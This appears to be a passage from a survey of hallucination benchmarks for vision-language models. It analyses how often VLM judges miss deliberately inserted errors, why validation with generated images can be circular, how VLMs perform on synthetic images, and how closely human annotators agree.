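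In the opposite round trip, from a prompt to a picture and back to a caption, the caption may omit something the picture shows, a weakness found in the experiments with TIFA.

### How often do frontier judges miss deliberate damage?

Most recent benchmarks use a VLM as the judge. Researchers usually validate such a judge by correlating its scores with people's, which doesn't show what kinds of error it overlooks. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) tested this more directly with a benchmark called FOCUS, which added errors to good outputs and measured whether judges detected them.

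Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 600 questions about images, and Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures from 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then put an error into each answer and, for each picture, wrote an instruction for the image model to edit one in. People reviewed every result and rejected errors that were too obvious.

FOCUS has 4,089 altered outputs. In 992 of them the change is harmless, such as a paraphrase, and a good judge shouldn't penalise it. The other 3,097 contain real damage of 39 types, in 1,253 texts and 1,844 pictures. (The paper's figure of 40 types includes harmless changes as a type.)

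The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, with three scoring formats:

- In single scoring, the judge rates one output at a time. It misses the damage if the damaged version gets the same score as the original.
- In pairwise comparison, it sees both versions and picks the better one. It misses the damage if it doesn't pick the original alone. Khan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders.
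- In reference-guided scoring, it rates the damaged version with the original as a reference. It misses the damage if it gives full marks.

For the first two formats, Khan and colleagues also varied the instructions. In some versions they added a general rubric or set of rules, in some they asked for separate verdicts on aspects such as completeness, and in some they did both. The table gives averages over the four judges, calculated from the published rates.

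| Format and instructions | Damage missed in texts | Damage missed in pictures | Harmless changes with no effect, texts | Harmless changes with no effect, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, plain | 40% | 52% | 46% | 62% |
| Single, rubric | 42% | 52% | 46% | 63% |
| Single, aspects | 28% | 39% | 33% | 49% |
| Single, aspects and rubric | 29% | 38% | 34% | 46% |
| Pairwise, plain | 16% | 33% | 15% | 28% |
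| Pairwise, rules | 16% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| Pairwise, aspects | 14% | 23% | 15% | 14% |
| Pairwise, aspects and rules | 15% | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| Reference-guided | 19% | 27% | 23% | 34% |

The judges missed more damage in pictures than in texts in every format. Gemini had the lowest miss rates, 11.6% for texts and 17.7% for pictures, when it compared pairs on separate aspects. The highest miss rate was 56.3%, for one judge scoring single pictures with a rubric. A general rubric didn't help, but judging separate aspects in single scoring reduced misses by more than a quarter for texts and by a quarter for pictures.

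The last two columns give reason to doubt Khan and colleagues' conclusion that pairwise comparison is the most reliable format. A good judge would ignore nearly all harmless changes, but in pairwise comparison with separate aspects, only about 15% of them left the verdict unchanged. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge with two candidates tends to prefer one even when they are equally good.

If the table counts harmless pairs in the same way as damaged ones, the judges picked the original in about 85% of the harmless pairs, compared with 86% of the damaged text pairs and 77% of the damaged picture pairs. In that case, they may have been recognising the unedited version, perhaps from small traces of the editing, whether or not the change mattered.

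A fairer measure would be how much more often a judge penalises damage than a harmless change. With plain single scoring, the score changed for 60% of damaged texts and 54% of harmlessly altered ones, and for 48% of damaged pictures and 38% of harmlessly altered ones. These gaps are small but larger than those in pairwise comparison. On this reading, FOCUS shows that all three formats are weak and doesn't establish that pairwise comparison is best.

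### Which kinds of damage are hardest to notice?

When scoring single texts, the judges had the most trouble with errors about what is visible, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador or adding a statue to a park, and errors about meaning and culture, such as calling a kimono a sari. The first group includes the standard hallucinations of captioning models, so single-text scoring is weak on the errors that matter most in a hallucination benchmark. The judges missed considerably fewer errors in both groups when they compared texts in pairs.

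For pictures, errors of physical plausibility were the hardest for the judges in both single scoring and pairwise comparison. These include shadows that point towards the light and idioms drawn literally, which resemble the over-realized comparisons in OverReal. Clashes within a scene, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, were the easiest to notice. Errors in written text were unexpectedly hard when the judges had a reference picture.

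FOCUS groups added and missing objects in pictures into a single error type, so it can't show whether judges overlook additions more often than omissions. Some of its damaged examples contain no hallucination, such as a caption that says "vehicle" instead of "Tesla", which is vaguer but still true. The error types also differ between texts and pictures, so the gap between the directions partly reflects which errors the researchers chose.

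This may help explain why GPT-4V did better on pictures than on texts in MHaluBench. In that benchmark, the verifier was given a list of separate claims to check, and the errors were ones that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 had made on their own. In FOCUS, the judge had to rate a whole picture from a much stronger generator, and reviewers had kept the picture's error because it was subtle.

Khan and colleagues also tested three possible remedies. More reasoning helped only when the judges scored single texts. A medium amount worked best for single pictures, and more reasoning generally made the verdicts worse in pairwise comparisons.

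Switching to a different correct reference made Gemini miss more of the damaged texts but fewer of the damaged pictures. With a differently worded reference text, it missed 19% of the damaged texts, up from 15%. With a different reference picture, it missed 16% of the damaged pictures, down from 22%, and Qwen's miss rate fell from 28% to 17%. A judge that compares texts may rely too much on how similar the wording is.

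Reading the judges' explanations helped a little. Sometimes a judge mentioned an error but didn't lower the score, mostly in single scoring.

### Can a judge be both accurate and unreliable?

VLM judges look more reliable in other tests. In *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write prompts, the judges were more than 90% accurate on images, measured against expert labels for 360 prompt-image pairs. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall accuracy, at 95.5%. The judges first retrieved similar examples from memory, which raised Gemini 3's rank correlation with the experts on subjective ratings from 0.51 to 0.77.

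The two results are compatible. Suppose 10% of the claims about a set of pictures are false, and a judge accepts every true claim but misses half of the false ones. Its accuracy is still 95%. Strong generators make few errors, so a benchmark that compares them depends on catching those errors, and the judge's miss rate matters more than its accuracy.

Judges can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues report a case in which a judge failed a picture because it mistook the writing on a character's nautical chart for an unwanted annotation. The same judge also misjudged the orientation of human figures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tests for both kinds of weakness by checking whether a judge notices minor objects and whether it accepts impossible content that the prompt calls for. A judge that relied only on what pictures usually show would fail a correct picture of a purple elephant on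 the moon.

### Why is some of the evidence circular?

Researchers use VLMs to grade generated pictures even though VLMs hallucinate, and they test VLMs on generated pictures that may be wrong. *AMVICC* (2026) looks for the same weaknesses in both kinds of model. It avoids the first problem by using people to grade the pictures, because its researchers had found that VLMs reason poorly about images. They still used GPT-4 to grade the VLMs' written answers, and they warn that the model could force a vague answer into one of the available options.

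Three benchmarks in the survey by Chen and colleagues test VLMs on generated pictures:

- For OpenCHAIR, a language model writes varied captions and Stable Diffusion draws them.
- ODE uses a graph of which objects appear together to choose common, rare and fictional combinations, and Stable Diffusion draws these.
- VHtest finds MS-COCO images that are likely to cause hallucinations, and DALL-E 3 draws more pictures like them.

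These methods have an advantage over MS-COCO because they can produce any number of unusual scenes, and the VLM can't have seen the pictures in training.

The generator may not draw what its prompt says. Suppose the prompt describes a kitchen with a knife, and the generator leaves out the knife. If the benchmark takes its labels from the prompt, it marks a VLM wrong for correctly reporting no knife. It also gives credit to a VLM that reports a knife only because it assumes every kitchen has one, which is the error the benchmark is meant to detect.

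The effect could be large. If each generator's pictures in XTC-Bench were used as a benchmark without checking the labels, a VLM with perfect vision would score only 62% to 89% on questions about the requested objects, according to the software's count.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that a hallucination benchmark is valid only if each image shows what its designers intended, and that existing benchmarks check this only indirectly. People can avoid circular validation by checking the images themselves. In VHtest, people helped write the questions and assessed the VLMs' captions, which is safer but limits the benchmark's size.

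Researchers can also insert errors on purpose, as Khan and colleagues did, so that they know where the errors are. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to image restoration, the field where "hallucination" first described invented pixels. They call the underlying problem a circular dependency, because studying hallucinations requires labels, but hallucinations are ambiguous and expensive to label.

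HalluGen inserts one to three false patches while it restores a degraded brain scan. From 1,450 scans, it produced 2,900 images with hallucinations in known places and 1,450 without. Two experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

Artificial errors can be easier to find than natural ones, even when they look realistic. In DetailVerifyBench, VLMs were much better at locating errors that another model had inserted into a caption than errors that the captioning model had made itself. If the same is true of pictures, the miss rates in FOCUS could understate how often natural errors are missed, although its reviewers kept the artificial errors subtle.

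### Do VLMs make more mistakes on generated images?

If VLMs are worse at reading generated pictures than photographs, a judge validated on photographs will be less reliable when it grades an image generator. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are worse by making synthetic copies of the photographs in POPE and AMBER. GPT-4V described each photograph, GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human labels, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated several versions from it. The researchers removed versions in which software found extra or missing objects, then kept the one that best matched the photograph and its labels.

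On the random version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 90.0% on the photographs to 84.4% on the copies, and Qwen-VL's fell from 86.1% to 78.4%. Gao and colleagues describe this as a hallucination bias caused by synthetic images. But their figures also include how often each model answered yes, and since half of the questions concern absent objects, the two kinds of error can be separated:

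| Model and images | Yes for objects labelled present | Yes for objects labelled absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, photographs | 91.2% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, synthetic copies | 79.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-VL, photographs | 74.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-VL, synthetic copies | 59.5% | 2.7% |

Almost all of the drop comes from objects labelled as present. The models hardly became more likely to report absent objects, so in these answers the synthetic images mainly caused them to miss objects rather than invent them. Some of the "missed" objects may have been absent from the synthetic images or too badly drawn to recognise, and the filtering software could have overlooked such cases.

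Free descriptions are better evidence for the claim that VLMs invent more. On AMBER, the share of invented objects rose from 7.2% to 12.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 6.8% to 10.0% for Qwen-VL. The descriptions also covered fewer of the real objects. But if Stable Diffusion had added an object that wasn't labelled, it would still count as the VLM's invention.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now an old generator, and newer comparisons suggest that image quality matters a great deal. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which tests cultural knowledge rather than hallucination, compared VLMs' accuracy on generated images and on photographs people found on the web. Accuracy was 21.3 points lower with images from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.7 points lower with images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Such a large difference between two generators is hard to explain if VLMs have trouble with images just because they are synthetic.

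Other tests still find a gap between synthetic and real images. In *What's in Common?* (2025), which asks VLMs what several scenes share, synthetic scenes were generally harder than real ones. The synthetic scenes also contained odd combinations, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, so unfamiliar content could explain the difference. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compared VLMs' descriptions of street scenes with people's. The VLMs agreed with people less on 50 synthetic scenes than on 50 photographs, but the ranking of the VLMs stayed the same. A benchmark of synthetic images might therefore rank VLMs correctly even if its measured error rates are wrong.

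A VLM might also do better on images from a related generator, which matters for FOCUS because Gemini models made both the original images and the damage. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested this on a small set of Gemini-generated images and found no clear advantage for Gemini 2.5 Pro over other strong models. It also reports an anomaly in newer Gemini models' results on synthetic images, which changing the answer options didn't explain. Gemini's low miss rates in FOCUS may be genuine, but they would be more convincing if they held up on outputs from another company's models.

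### How closely do people agree?

Every test of a judge relies on human labels at some point, and how much people agree depends on what they label. The table compares kappa values from several studies. MHaluBench uses Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people.

| What people had to decide | Benchmark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given claim is hallucinatory | MHaluBench | 0.82 |
| Whether a caption asserts that an object is present | NAME-Bench | 0.79 |
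| Whether a picture over-realizes something the prompt mentions | OverReal | 0.75 |
| Which of four labels fits the picture | OverReal | 0.68 |
| Which regions of a restored image are hallucinated | *HalluGen* | 0.30 |

People agree most when they check a single claim that someone has already written down. They agree less when they have to judge what a prompt called for, and much less when they have to find the errors themselves. The kappa values aren't strictly comparable, because kappa also depends on the number of labels and how common each one is.

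The low value for *HalluGen* comes from two experts who marked regions in 50 images. They may have disagreed more about where an error began and ended than about whether the image was wrong. For example, two experts could notice the same false fold in a brain scan but mark different patches. Experts would probably agree more if they labeled whole images, but those labels wouldn't show whether a detector had found the right error.
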